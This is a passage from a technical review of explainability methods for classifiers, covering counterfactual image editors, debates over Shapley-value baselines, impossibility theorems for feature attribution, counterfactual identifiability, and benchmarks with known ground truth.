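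SCE has the highest non-adversarial rate on four of the six tasks. On a fifth, the square, only ACE scores higher, with a perfect score based on the 3% of images for which it found a counterfactual. The comparison may favour SCE because SCE searches on a trained copy of the classifier and the test uses another trained copy. The two copies may share smoother behaviour that the original lacks.

A different measure avoids this problem. The team gave the counterfactuals to a simulated user that had the correct labels, retrained the classifier on the user's corrections, and measured what share of the classifier's errors this removed. For the square, SCE's counterfactuals removed 93% of the errors, and the next best method's removed 9%. SCE's lead was much smaller on tissue, where it removed 22% and FastDiME removed 16%.

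The team also removed parts of SCE one at a time, but only on the square task. Without the diffusion model's projection onto the data manifold, the flip rate fell from 100% to 48.5%, the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%, and the share of errors that retraining removed from 93.4% to 32.8%. Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives the share of images with a counterfactual that also worked on the copy, which was about 96% with the projection and 20% without it. Without the smoothing, the search changed the decision for only 2% of the images.

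These results support the use of a generative model, but the drawings vary only in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. A diffusion model can learn such a set of images almost perfectly. It approximates the data manifold less accurately for images of tissue or faces, so the projection may help less or introduce errors.

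### Changes that nobody asked for

Qiao and colleagues show photographs that ACE altered until an age classifier changed its answer from "young" to "old". Some of the women in the altered photographs have dark patches on their chins. The team attributes the patches to a correlation in the training photographs, where older men more often have beards. They don't count these cases, so the examples show that the fault exists but not how common it is.

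Their own method, CECAS, tries to prevent such changes. It splits the classifier's internal features into those that cause the label and those that only accompany it, and penalises changes to the second group. When the smile was edited, CECAS changed the fewest other attributes, averaging 2.42 per image, compared with 2.52 for DiME and 2.76 for ACE. When age was edited, DiME changed the fewest, averaging 4.00, compared with 5.33 for CECAS and 5.73 for ACE.

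It is also unclear whether the dark chins are a fault. If the age classifier responds to beards, a patch on the chin correctly shows what would change its decision, even if it looks ugly. Qiao and colleagues found that the flip rate drops as the penalty on accompanying features increases, and concluded that many earlier successes relied on shortcuts. Someone testing the classifier would want to know about those shortcuts, which the penalty hides, but someone who wants to know what makes a person look older would prefer the images made with the penalty.

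Alternatively, the classifier may ignore chins, and the diffusion model may have added the patch because beards accompany other signs of age in its training data. A direct test would be to darken only the chin in photographs of women and run the classifier on the edited images. If the predicted age doesn't change, the patch came from the diffusion model.

In attribute editing, an unintended change is always a fault, because it leads to a wrong estimate of the attribute's effect. Consider an illustrative model that ignores attribute A completely. Attribute B raises its output by 0.4. An editor that is supposed to change only A also adds B in 30% of the images. The average change in output is

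$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12,$$

so A appears to have an effect of 0.12. More images won't help, since the average approaches 0.12 and not zero. If the model did respond to A, with an effect of −0.12, the same editor would make A look irrelevant.

Examining the images individually would show that 70% have no change and 30% have a change of 0.4, a pattern hidden by the average. An independent detector for B can help separate the two groups, but it has to be accurate. Suppose that in 100 edited images it detects 20 of the 30 cases in which B changed, and the researcher discards those 20. Ten of the remaining 80 images still contain the change, so A still appears to have an effect of 10 × 0.4/80 = 0.05.

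Rasal and colleagues had this problem in preliminary experiments, where adding or removing a smile sometimes also removed hair or glasses. They reduced it by giving the editor four more attributes (male, wearing lipstick, bald and wearing a hat) and holding these fixed during the edit. This method requires researchers to anticipate which attributes might change and to have labels for them.

### Editors that suppress unlikely combinations

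The concept-based method of Oueslati and colleagues, C-VCE, learns which attributes occur together, which is one way to avoid ugly results. Its diffusion model contains a layer that represents named attributes, such as "smiling" or "young", as numbers between 0 and 1. The user changes one of these numbers, and the model denoises the photograph to match. A mask computed from a classifier's gradient restricts the edit to the relevant parts of the face.

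C-VCE works well for smiles. It produced the smile in 98% of the photographs, and L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on compressed codes, did so in almost all of them, but C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less on average. L-DVCE often gave people glowing teeth, and a standard face detector failed on 3.8% of its results, compared with 2.4% for C-VCE.

The two methods differ when the requested combination is rare. Oueslati and colleagues asked both to add beards to photographs of women and measured success with an independent classifier. L-DVCE succeeded in 75% of cases, though the beards looked pasted on. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% and otherwise left the face mostly unchanged. The team regards C-VCE's behavior as an advantage because the result stays consistent with the correlations in the training photographs.

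Neither outcome is satisfactory for testing a classifier. To find out whether a gender classifier relies on beards, a researcher needs images of bearded women, because beards and gender almost always go together in ordinary photographs, as shape and position did in the toy problem with stars and moons. C-VCE hardly ever produces such an image, and L-DVCE produces one with visible artefacts. If the classifier's output then changes, either the beard or the artefacts could be responsible.

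The suppression is easy to notice when it blocks an edit entirely, but harder to notice when the edit succeeds and also changes correlated features. When Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to make women look male, it kept their long hair, since the training photographs include men with long hair, but it removed their makeup. If a classifier responds to makeup and not to any other sign of gender, its output will change after this edit, and a researcher who reads the change as an effect of gender will be wrong. Realism scores won't reveal the problem, because the image looks natural.

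A researcher could edit only the makeup and compare the effect with that of the gender edit. She could also hold makeup fixed, as Rasal and colleagues did with lipstick, but the editor would then have to generate men with makeup, a combination that is again unlikely given its training data. Where a more balanced collection of faces exists, training the editor on it would be a better solution.

### Vegetation curves from satellite data

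The evaluations described so far use photographs, tissue, handwritten digits or simple drawings. In *Towards Explainable Land Cover Mapping*, Dantas, Marcos and Ienco (2023) made counterfactuals from satellite data for 2,338 square kilometres around the town of Koumbia in Burkina Faso. Their study predates the diffusion methods of 2025 and 2026, and its networks are small by current standards. Each input is the vegetation index of a single 10-metre pixel on 24 dates in 2020, which forms a curve over time rather than a two-dimensional map. The index ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher where plants are greener. A classifier assigns each curve to a type of land cover, such as forest, shrubland or cereals.

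Dantas and colleagues trained a second network to produce the change $\delta$ for any given curve, so that the counterfactual is $x + \delta$. Three losses shape this change. The first lowers the probability of the original class without naming a new one, so the results also show which classes the model treats as neighbours. The second comes from a third network, which learns to tell counterfactuals from real curves and penalises those that it can recognise. The last is the distance term,

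$$\sum_t d(t, \tilde{t})^2\, |\delta_t|,$$

where $\tilde{t}$ is the date with the largest change and $d(t, \tilde{t})$ is the number of steps between the two dates. A change far from $\tilde{t}$ costs more, which keeps the alteration within one part of the year.

In the examples shown, shrubland is turned into forest by raising the vegetation index between July and October, and forest into shrubland by lowering it in those months. A remote-sensing expert can judge whether these changes are sensible because each has a date, a size and a physical meaning.

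The team also trained the network without the realism loss and without the distance loss.

| Version | Class changed | Average total change over the 24 dates |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 43.8% | 0.76 |
| Without the realism loss | 83.7% | 1.69 |
| Without the distance loss | 99.6% | 23.3 |

A total change of 23.3 over 24 dates means the index changes by almost 1, the most the network can produce, on every date. Nearly every curve changes class, but it is impossible to tell from such a curve which season matters. With all losses included, more than half of the curves keep their class, so the method provides no explanation for them.

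To test realism, Dantas and colleagues used an algorithm that marks unusual curves as outliers. The full method turned 164 normal curves into outliers, compared with 4,338 for the version without the realism loss. Judging by these counts, the test seems to have included all the altered curves, even those whose class stayed the same. A curve that has barely changed is almost certain to look realistic, so the result for the full method is probably too favourable. Testing only the curves whose class changed would give a fairer figure.

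## What theory says about inputs outside the training data

An image-editing model trained on photographs tends to keep together features that occurred together in them, while a researcher drawing a map by hand can separate any two features. Researchers disagree about whether a test should separate such features. A two-pixel example illustrates most of the dispute.

### Three models that agree on every real image

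Suppose that an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that they are equal in every image anyone has collected. Three models compute

$$A = x_1, \qquad B = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad C = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2).$$

A real image has the form $(t, t)$, and all three models return $t$ for it, so no test on real images can tell them apart. For the probe image (1, 0), they return 1, 2 and 0.5.

These models are linear, so the probe (1, 0) gives the weight of the first pixel, the probe (0, 1) gives the weight of the second, and the two together determine the whole function. A neural network is not linear, so a probe shows its output at only one point. For example, adding the term $100\,x_2(x_1 - x_2)$ to model A gives a new model that still returns $t$ for every real image and 1 for the probe (1, 0), but returns 26 for (1, 0.5), where A returns 1.

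A, B and C treat real images identically, so the probes can't show a difference in how they do it. The differences the probes do find may come from the random weights at the start of training. Suppose that a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is trained by gradient descent with small steps. Each training image has two equal pixels, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training brings the sum of the weights to 1, but their difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random starting value, and the output for (1, 0) ends up as $(1 + d)/2$. The model becomes B if $d$ starts at 3 and C if $d$ starts at 0. Something similar may explain why the ten flare networks of Bhattacharjee and colleagues had nearly the same skill but gave very different outputs for the same drawn discs.

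The difference matters once the two pixels stop being equal. If a sensor fault blanks the second pixel, (1, 0) becomes a real image, and someone who has run the probe already knows how each model will respond to it.

### Filling in the missing pixel

The dispute over such inputs arose from *Shapley values*, a saliency method borrowed from game theory. The method reveals an image's pixels one at a time, credits each pixel with the resulting change in the model's expected output, and averages the credit over all possible orders. To compute an expected output, it has to fill in the hidden pixels. It can draw them from their overall distribution, ignoring the revealed pixels, or only from values that occur together with the revealed ones.

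*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares these options for model A, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the only real images, each equally common. The average output is 0.5 and the output for (1, 1) is 1, so the pixels share 0.5 of credit. If the method fills in pixels independently, revealing the first pixel raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and revealing the second changes nothing. If it fills in only values that occur together, whichever pixel is revealed first raises the expected output to 1, because the other pixel must also be 1, so each gets half the credit. The same calculation for all three models gives the following values.

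| Model | Pixels filled in independently | Pixels filled in to match |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| B | 1 and −0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Janzing and colleagues defend the independent version. They distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the numbers entered into the program. The properties may depend on each other, but anyone can enter any numbers, and the output depends only on those numbers. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and leave the others at the values they usually take. We only need to know that a program's inputs cause its output, not what causes what in the outside world. This method also gives the unused pixel of model A no credit, which is correct if the question is what the function uses.

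Their experiments add little to this argument. They computed both versions for linear models and found that the independent one had smaller errors. But they defined the right answer as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the independent version computes for a linear model. The main worry about neural networks is also that they behave strangely on unrealistic inputs, and a linear model can't do that.

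### Staying on the data manifold

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the matching version, which never runs the model on an image like (1, 0). They say the independent version has a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem because it runs the model on inputs unlike its training data. For Model A with the extra term, an explanation that includes the output of 26 would describe something that never affects a real image.

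Their argument about concealment is harder to answer. Suppose the first pixel encodes a person's sex and a regulator forbids its use. The developer replaces model A with a model that returns $x_2$. Every real person gets the same output, but the independent Shapley value for sex is now zero. Frye and colleagues did this with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the independent Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The matching values were similar for both networks.

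They also built a test with a known answer. Each of 10,000 data points had 20 features, all of them noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features followed the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers without error. A correct explanation of an outlier gives those five features the most credit. The independent version failed to do this in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest, while the matching version failed far less often. The independent version failed because filling in features independently combines parts of unlike points, which creates new outliers.

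The detector was right to call these artificial points outliers, because they broke the usual correlations. The experiment shows that an average over artificial points is a bad baseline for explaining why a real point is unusual. It is weaker evidence against running the model on one artificial point and reporting the output.

Staying on the manifold can also hide differences between models. In the table, the matching version gives the same explanation for all three models, although blanking a pixel would affect them differently. Frye and colleagues accept this, and say that their values represent the information in a feature rather than its place in the formula. They show that for a perfect model, the values depend only on the data. The values would therefore not help an engineer who has to choose between A and B because sensors sometimes fail.

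### The purpose of the explanation

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which of the two versions is right depends on what the explanation is for, and they give an example for each.

A person who is refused a loan wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking, because the matching ranking assigns importance to features that the model doesn't use. In the two-pixel example, an applicant assessed by model A would gain nothing by changing $x_2$.

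A biologist may want to know which genes affect the response to a drug, rather than which genes one particular model uses. To study this case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They used a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The matching ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the independent ranking did. Similarly, if two pixels always have the same value, the data can't show which one matters, so it makes sense to follow up both.

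The biologist can also change how the model is trained. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes, and the independent ranking then recovered more of the genes than it had without the penalty. In the two-pixel example, C has the smallest sum of squared weights of all linear models that fit the data, so a penalty on large weights would select it. Toms and colleagues used such a penalty for their El Niño network, so its optimised map is a better guide to the ocean than to what an arbitrary network with the same accuracy would use.

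*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete at once. In the two-pixel example, a ranking faithful to model A puts the first pixel on top, while one faithful to the equally accurate model $x_2$ puts the second on top. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the pixels tied.

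If the inputs were independent, both versions would give the same values and there would be no dispute. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest describing the data by independent underlying factors and changing those. The code of a generator network serves a similar purpose for photographs. In the example, the only independent factor is the common brightness $t$. Raising it raises all three outputs equally, so a test that varies only $t$ can't distinguish A from B.

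Researchers face the same choice when they use probe images. A drawing of two discs shows how the network responds to a chosen input, including one that may never occur among real magnetograms. Such a test can show that the network responds to a shortcut when it appears alone, but other evidence is needed to say how much the shortcut contributes to the output for ordinary images.

### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

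The same choice arises in the minimal-change search, because the nearest image with a different prediction is often off the manifold. Suppose people call a two-pixel image bright if its average brightness is at least 0.5, and each model labels an image bright if its output is at least 0.5. For each model, the table shows the image nearest to (0.2, 0.2) that the model labels bright.

| Model | Nearest image labelled bright | Distance | Average brightness |
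|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B | (0.32, 0.14) | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.5 |

The search produces a real bright image for model C, but for A and B it produces an image that people would still call dark. The same procedure gives different results depending on the angle at which the model's boundary between dark and bright crosses the line of real images. C's boundary is perpendicular to that line, so the shortest way across the boundary is to brighten both pixels. B's boundary is strongly tilted, so the shortest way across it leaves the line of real images. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews a proposed explanation of adversarial examples in large networks, which is that the networks' boundaries are tilted in this way.

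Freiesleben proposes two properties that distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. The model must get an adversarial example wrong, but it may get a counterfactual explanation right. A counterfactual explanation must also be the closest input with the desired output, because philosophers traditionally judge "if this had been so" by the most similar possible world in which it is so. An adversarial example only has to be close enough to escape notice. For instance, model B misclassifies the image (0.33, 0.14), although it also misclassifies a closer one.

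By these definitions, the results for A and B are both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Freiesleben's loan example shows that an adversarial example can also be a useful explanation. An applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan. If she instead gets it by claiming two more pets than she has, she has fooled the bank's model. But the bank would want to know that pets affect the decision, so the attack is also a good explanation of a fault in the model.

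The criterion based on the right answer is hard to apply to synthetic maps. People can check that an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but nobody can say whether two uniform discs of 2,000 gauss are about to flare, because no such region exists. It is therefore unclear whether a network is wrong about them or whether they are adversarial examples.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold instead that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. In their view, a change explains something if we can describe it in terms we understand, such as a salary, and a list of pixel changes has no such description. They conclude that researchers must learn to interpret a network's hidden layers. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial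 Examples*, support the formal part of this view. They identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart the methods' solutions can be.

In practice, researchers often get a meaningful change by restricting the search. Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) did this in *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations* for a network that assigns photographs of skin lesions to seven disease groups. Their basic search had no information about what real lesions look like. It changed the predicted disease through invisible alterations, almost always in the skin around the lesion. They then added a second network, trained to estimate the classifier's error, and penalised images with a high estimated error. With this penalty, the search altered features of the lesion itself that doctors use, such as its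 border and colour.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues regard the invisible alterations as useless for understanding the classifier, but the alterations do show that its output can change while the lesion stays the same. They don't show whether the surrounding skin influences diagnoses of unaltered photographs. It might, because according to one theory that Freiesleben describes, adversarial examples exploit patterns that people overlook but that predict the label.

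The restricted search has the opposite weakness. In the two-pixel example, a search limited to images with equal pixels returns (0.5, 0.5) for every model. Goldwasser and Hooker describe their search through a generator's codes as producing an adversarial example on the data manifold. With a perfect generator, such a search can't show how a model differs from others that behave the same way on realistic images.

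### What an attribution can't tell

Some saliency methods have trouble even with a single pixel, where correlation between pixels cannot interfere. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the values it assigns to the pixels add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a baseline. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each pixel, every pixel gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the common version of Shapley values, have both properties.

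The user wants to know how the output changes when one pixel changes slightly from its current value. With one pixel and a black baseline, a complete method must return $f(x) - f(0)$. The table describes three models, each linear between the points shown, for an input of $x = 1$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
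| Q | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

P and Q have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises the output of P and lowers that of Q. P and R behave identically near the input, yet R has an attribution of zero, from which a user could easily and wrongly conclude that the pixel doesn't matter. The attribution depends on the output at 0, which is far from the range the user asked about.

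Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of pixels under two conditions:

- The pixel can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range that the user asks about. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel is nearly black.
- The class of possible models includes functions that follow any behaviour of interest within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

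Now take any two different behaviours within the range, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution alone. Let the *sensitivity* be the lowest probability with which the rule recognises a falling model, over all falling models in the class, and the *specificity* the same for rising models. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

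A coin toss that ignores the model reaches equality, with 0.5 for both. So no such rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

This describes the worst case, and trained networks might rarely resemble Q, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of small images. They used five methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but all five methods were close to chance on the images. The image tests concerned single pixels, usually changed by up to a tenth of their range. Few people use a heat map to learn about one pixel, and these results are weaker evidence about whether heat maps can locate a larger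 object.

### Why direct queries escape the theorem

To distinguish P from Q, the user can run the model at 0.9 and 1.1. The theorem limits what she can infer from an attribution, and she no longer relies on one. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a test needs if the output can't change by more than $L$ times the change in a pixel. Suppose that the user wants to detect whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when the pixel moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ runs at random points, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

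$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs are enough for a probability above 90%. If the model's output can change a hundred times as steeply ($L = 100$), it takes about 575 runs. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels and $L = 1$.

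Nobody can search all combinations of a magnetogram's 65,536 pixels in this way. Drawing discs reduces the problem to a few numbers, such as the radius. Plotting the model's output against the radius is a direct query about one feature and takes only a few dozen runs. An occlusion map is also a set of direct queries, but only about the effect of covering a patch.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as Grad-CAM and plain gradients, though plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't rule out that some property of real training makes attributions more informative than the worst case. Nobody had worked out which questions the more efficient methods that search for an informative mask are guaranteed to answer.

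It also doesn't settle the dispute about the manifold. The user asks about changing one pixel while the others stay fixed, and in the two-pixel example any such change produces an image off the line of real images. Direct queries give the correct answer about the function, but they can't show that this was the right question to ask.

Correlated pixels cause a separate difficulty even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) includes an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas the result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires a rich class of models. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes assigning importance to groups of features instead. If the two pixels form one group, models A, B and C all give that group a value of 0.5 for the image (1, 1). The explanation is then the same for every model that fits the data, but it no longer shows which pixel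 each model uses.

### What this patient's scan would have looked like

Testing a model on an edited image requires no theory of where images come from. If the output is 0.3 higher for an edited scan than for the original, that is true however someone made the edit. The claim that a particular patient would have received a different output on another scanner is much stronger, because it depends on what her scan would have looked like there.

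Data may not settle this. Suppose, for example, a hospital randomly assigns patients to scanner A or B and scans each patient once. A bright speck appears in 20% of the scans from A and 40% of those from B. If a patient's scan from A shows no speck, how likely is it that B would have shown one?

Of 100 patients, 80 have no speck on A. If B shows every speck that A shows, plus some more, then 20 of those 80 have one on B, and the answer is 25%. If specks on the two scanners are unrelated, the answer is 40%. If no patient would have a speck on both, all 40 with a speck on B are among the 80, and the answer is 50%. All three cases fit the hospital's data, and data from more patients wouldn't show which is right. Statisticians call such a quantity not *identifiable*. Choosing 25% means assuming that changing from A to B never removes a speck. The review of earlier work in *Exogenous Isomorphism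 for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) lists assumptions of this kind, called monotonicity, among the main ways to make such questions answerable.

The problem is worse for whole images. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that the distribution of counterfactual images is almost never identifiable from images and labels alone. Knowing which features affect which others is not enough either. In their example, an editor makes a woman in a photograph look older. A causal diagram in which age affects hair colour but not gender rules out turning her into a man, but it doesn't determine whether she would have gone grey.

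The diffusion editor of Rasal and colleagues assumes that separate sources of random variation are independent and that each step from causes to image can be reversed. These assumptions don't guarantee a unique counterfactual. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives a general method for constructing models that fit the data equally well but produce different counterfactuals. The method applies when the random part of an image has more than one dimension, even if the causal diagram is known and there are no hidden common causes.

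For example, suppose each scan has two pixels, which vary independently with the same bell-shaped distribution, centered on 0 for scanner A and on 1 for scanner B. One editor converts a scan from A to B by adding 1 to both pixels, and another swaps the pixels and then adds 1. Both reproduce the distribution of B scans exactly. But for a patient whose A scan is (2, 0), the first editor gives (3, 1) and the second gives (1, 3). If a diagnostic model returns the value of the first pixel, its output rises from 2 to 3 with the first editor and falls from 2 to 1 with the second.

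The wrong editor also passes the usual checks. Both editors reproduce a scan when nothing is changed, recover the original when a conversion is reversed, and create convincing B scans. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which describes another diffusion editor, uses reversibility as an empirical test of identifiability while acknowledging that exact identifiability "remains an open challenge". The two editors in this example show that even perfect reversibility can't establish identifiability.

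People know that scanners don't swap pixels, so they would reject an editor that does. That knowledge doesn't come from the two collections of scans, and it helps less when the difference is subtle, as with two editors that change the texture of a lung slightly differently. Pan and Bareinboim propose a weaker goal, in which the user names the features that must stay consistent and the editor guarantees consistency only for those. Scanning some patients on both machines would give more direct evidence, because it would show which pairs of scans belong together.

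Many tests of a model don't need the individual answer. In the example, both editors raise the model's average output by 1, and the hospital can confirm this without an editor by comparing the average outputs for patients it randomly assigned to A and to B.

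## Experiments in which the right answer is known

A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong about which features the network uses. To check one, researchers need a model whose important features they know in advance. They can write a formula that computes the label from the pixels and train a network to reproduce it. Or they can plant a feature in the training images, such as a watermark that usually accompanies one class, and confirm that the trained network depends on it. In both designs, the experimenters know less about the network than about the formula or watermark, because the network may reach the right outputs in a way that nobody intended.

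### Sea temperatures with a known formula

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes published a benchmark of this kind for map inputs in 2022. As Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, the benchmark begins with artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies. A computer draws the maps at random from a normal distribution with the same correlations as observed monthly maps, so neighbouring cells vary together and so do some distant regions. Each ocean cell $i$ has its own function $C_i$, which consists of straight pieces, and the label is the sum

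$$F(x) = \sum_i C_i(x_i).$$

Each term depends on only one cell, so the true contribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. Suppose one cell's function is 0 at an anomaly of 0 °C, rises by 2 per degree up to 1 °C, and falls by 1 per degree after that. At 1.5 °C, the cell contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the label.

With a million such maps, a fully connected network (one without convolutional filters) reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the labels. Mamalakis and colleagues used eight methods to compute saliency maps for the network and correlated these maps with the true contributions. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each cell's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value, matched or beat all the others. Integrated gradients, occlusion of one cell at a time, and one version of layerwise relevance propagation did about equally well. Two other methods based on relevance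 propagation failed because they could not show whether a cell raised or lowered the output. The plain gradient had almost no correlation with the true contributions.

These results test the methods less than they seem to. If every $C_i$ is zero at an anomaly of zero, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline returns exactly $C_i(x_i)$ when applied to the formula, and so does setting one cell to zero and recording the change. The definition of the right answer therefore guarantees that both methods succeed on the formula, as it did in the linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues. Only the network's departure from the formula remains to be measured.

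The plain gradient is also correct, since its value of −1 for the cell at 1.5 °C describes what a little more warming would do. Input × Gradient gives −1.5 for the same cell, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. The high benchmark score of Input × Gradient must therefore depend on the functions the researchers happened to draw, and the method could do worse on others.

### Networks that learn another formula

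The benchmark assumes that a network with nearly perfect outputs has learned the formula. Krell and colleagues set out to break that assumption by making the cells more and more alike. They used coarse maps with 460 ocean cells and strengthened the correlations in steps,

$$\Sigma_i = (1 - w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the table of correlations at step $i$, $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a table filled with ones, which would give all cells in a map the same value. For each of nine levels of correlation and four sizes of training set, from a thousand to a million maps, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. That made 360 networks.

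Strong correlations did not reduce the average agreement between the saliency maps and the formula. With the smallest training sets, agreement rose at first as the correlations strengthened, probably because the task became easier. But the spread grew considerably, so one network's map could match the formula well while a map from another equally accurate network matched it badly. The networks stayed close to the formula at every level of correlation only when they were trained on a million maps.

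Either the networks had learned different functions or the saliency methods had become less accurate. To find out which, the team set 50 random cells to zero, recorded the change in the network's output and compared it with the sum of those cells' saliency values. They repeated this 30 times per map. The sums matched the output changes about equally well as the correlations grew, so the team concluded that the saliency values were accurate and the networks had learned different functions. Similarly, the two-pixel models in the previous section agreed on every real image but gave different weights to the two pixels.

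The team's other evidence is weaker. When they merged cells into 2 × 2 blocks, agreement with the formula improved markedly, as one would expect if each network had divided the weight among neighbouring cells differently. Computing SHAP values for whole blocks also gave almost the same result as adding up the values of the single cells, which the team took as a sign that the correlations had not distorted SHAP. However, the two calculations agree for any sum of separate functions, whatever the correlations are, so a network trained to imitate such a sum was bound to come close. In earlier work on a network that forecasts fog, where no simple formula was available, Krell and other colleagues got opposite descriptions of the model depending on how they grouped the inputs.

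When the networks' maps agreed with each other, they also tended to agree with the true contributions. A climate researcher who has no formula to check against can train several networks from different starting weights and distrust any region where their maps differ. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because ten networks can all learn the same shortcut. Krell and colleagues note that they tested only fully connected networks and one kind of formula.

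### Pictures with one intact quarter

In the temperature benchmark, every cell contributes something. In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) instead made pictures in which one region holds all of the pattern and another holds none of it. They used cellular automata, which fill a picture row by row according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the three nearest pixels in the row above decide whether a pixel is black or white. Three pixels can form eight patterns, and the rule assigns one of two colours to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. The networks had to distinguish pictures made with a rule from shuffled copies.

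To test saliency methods, the team cut each 50 × 50 pixel picture into quarters. They left one quarter intact, shuffled the rows of another, shuffled the columns of a third, and shuffled both in the last. Shuffling both removes all trace of the rule, so a good saliency map should give that quarter the least importance and the intact quarter the most. The team scored each method by the ratio between the importance it gave to these two quarters, where 1 is no better than chance.

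The results depended heavily on the network. For VGG19, an older convolutional network, every gradient-based method except deconvolution ranked the quarters as expected when their positions stayed fixed, several with ratios of about 5. On retrained versions of two other convolutional networks, GoogleNet and ResNet18, only two methods did so. The ratios fell when the quarters changed places from picture to picture. Guided Backpropagation did best in that harder version, ahead of gradient saliency and Input × Gradient.

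Occlusion failed, as much because of the patch size as because of the method. Lei and colleagues covered three pixels at a time, but the intact quarter has 625 pixels and the rule is visible throughout it, so a network can easily recognize the rule without any three of them. A nearly blank occlusion map is therefore correct about three-pixel patches, but it can't be used to find the quarter. The 100-pixel square in the solar study of Bhattacharjee and colleagues was too large, since it could hide both sunspots at once. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an image, also failed, and it had practically no agreement with the true contributions in the tests of Krell and colleagues.

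In another experiment, Lei and colleagues made pictures with one rule on the left and a different one on the right. If one rule was much easier to learn, the network's accuracy was about what it would have been with that rule alone, whichever side it was on and even if it filled only a fifth of the picture. Researchers who plant two features therefore can't assume that the network uses both. Likewise, the partly shuffled quarters still contain some information, but a network that has an intact quarter may never learn to use that information, so a saliency map that leaves the shuffled quarters blank could be right. The team thinks this is a more likely explanation than a lack of sensitivity in the saliency methods. They did not test vision transformers, which have since become common.

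### Scrambling the weights

Another test doesn't need a planted feature. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, so a saliency map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did, even when the layers nearest the output were random.

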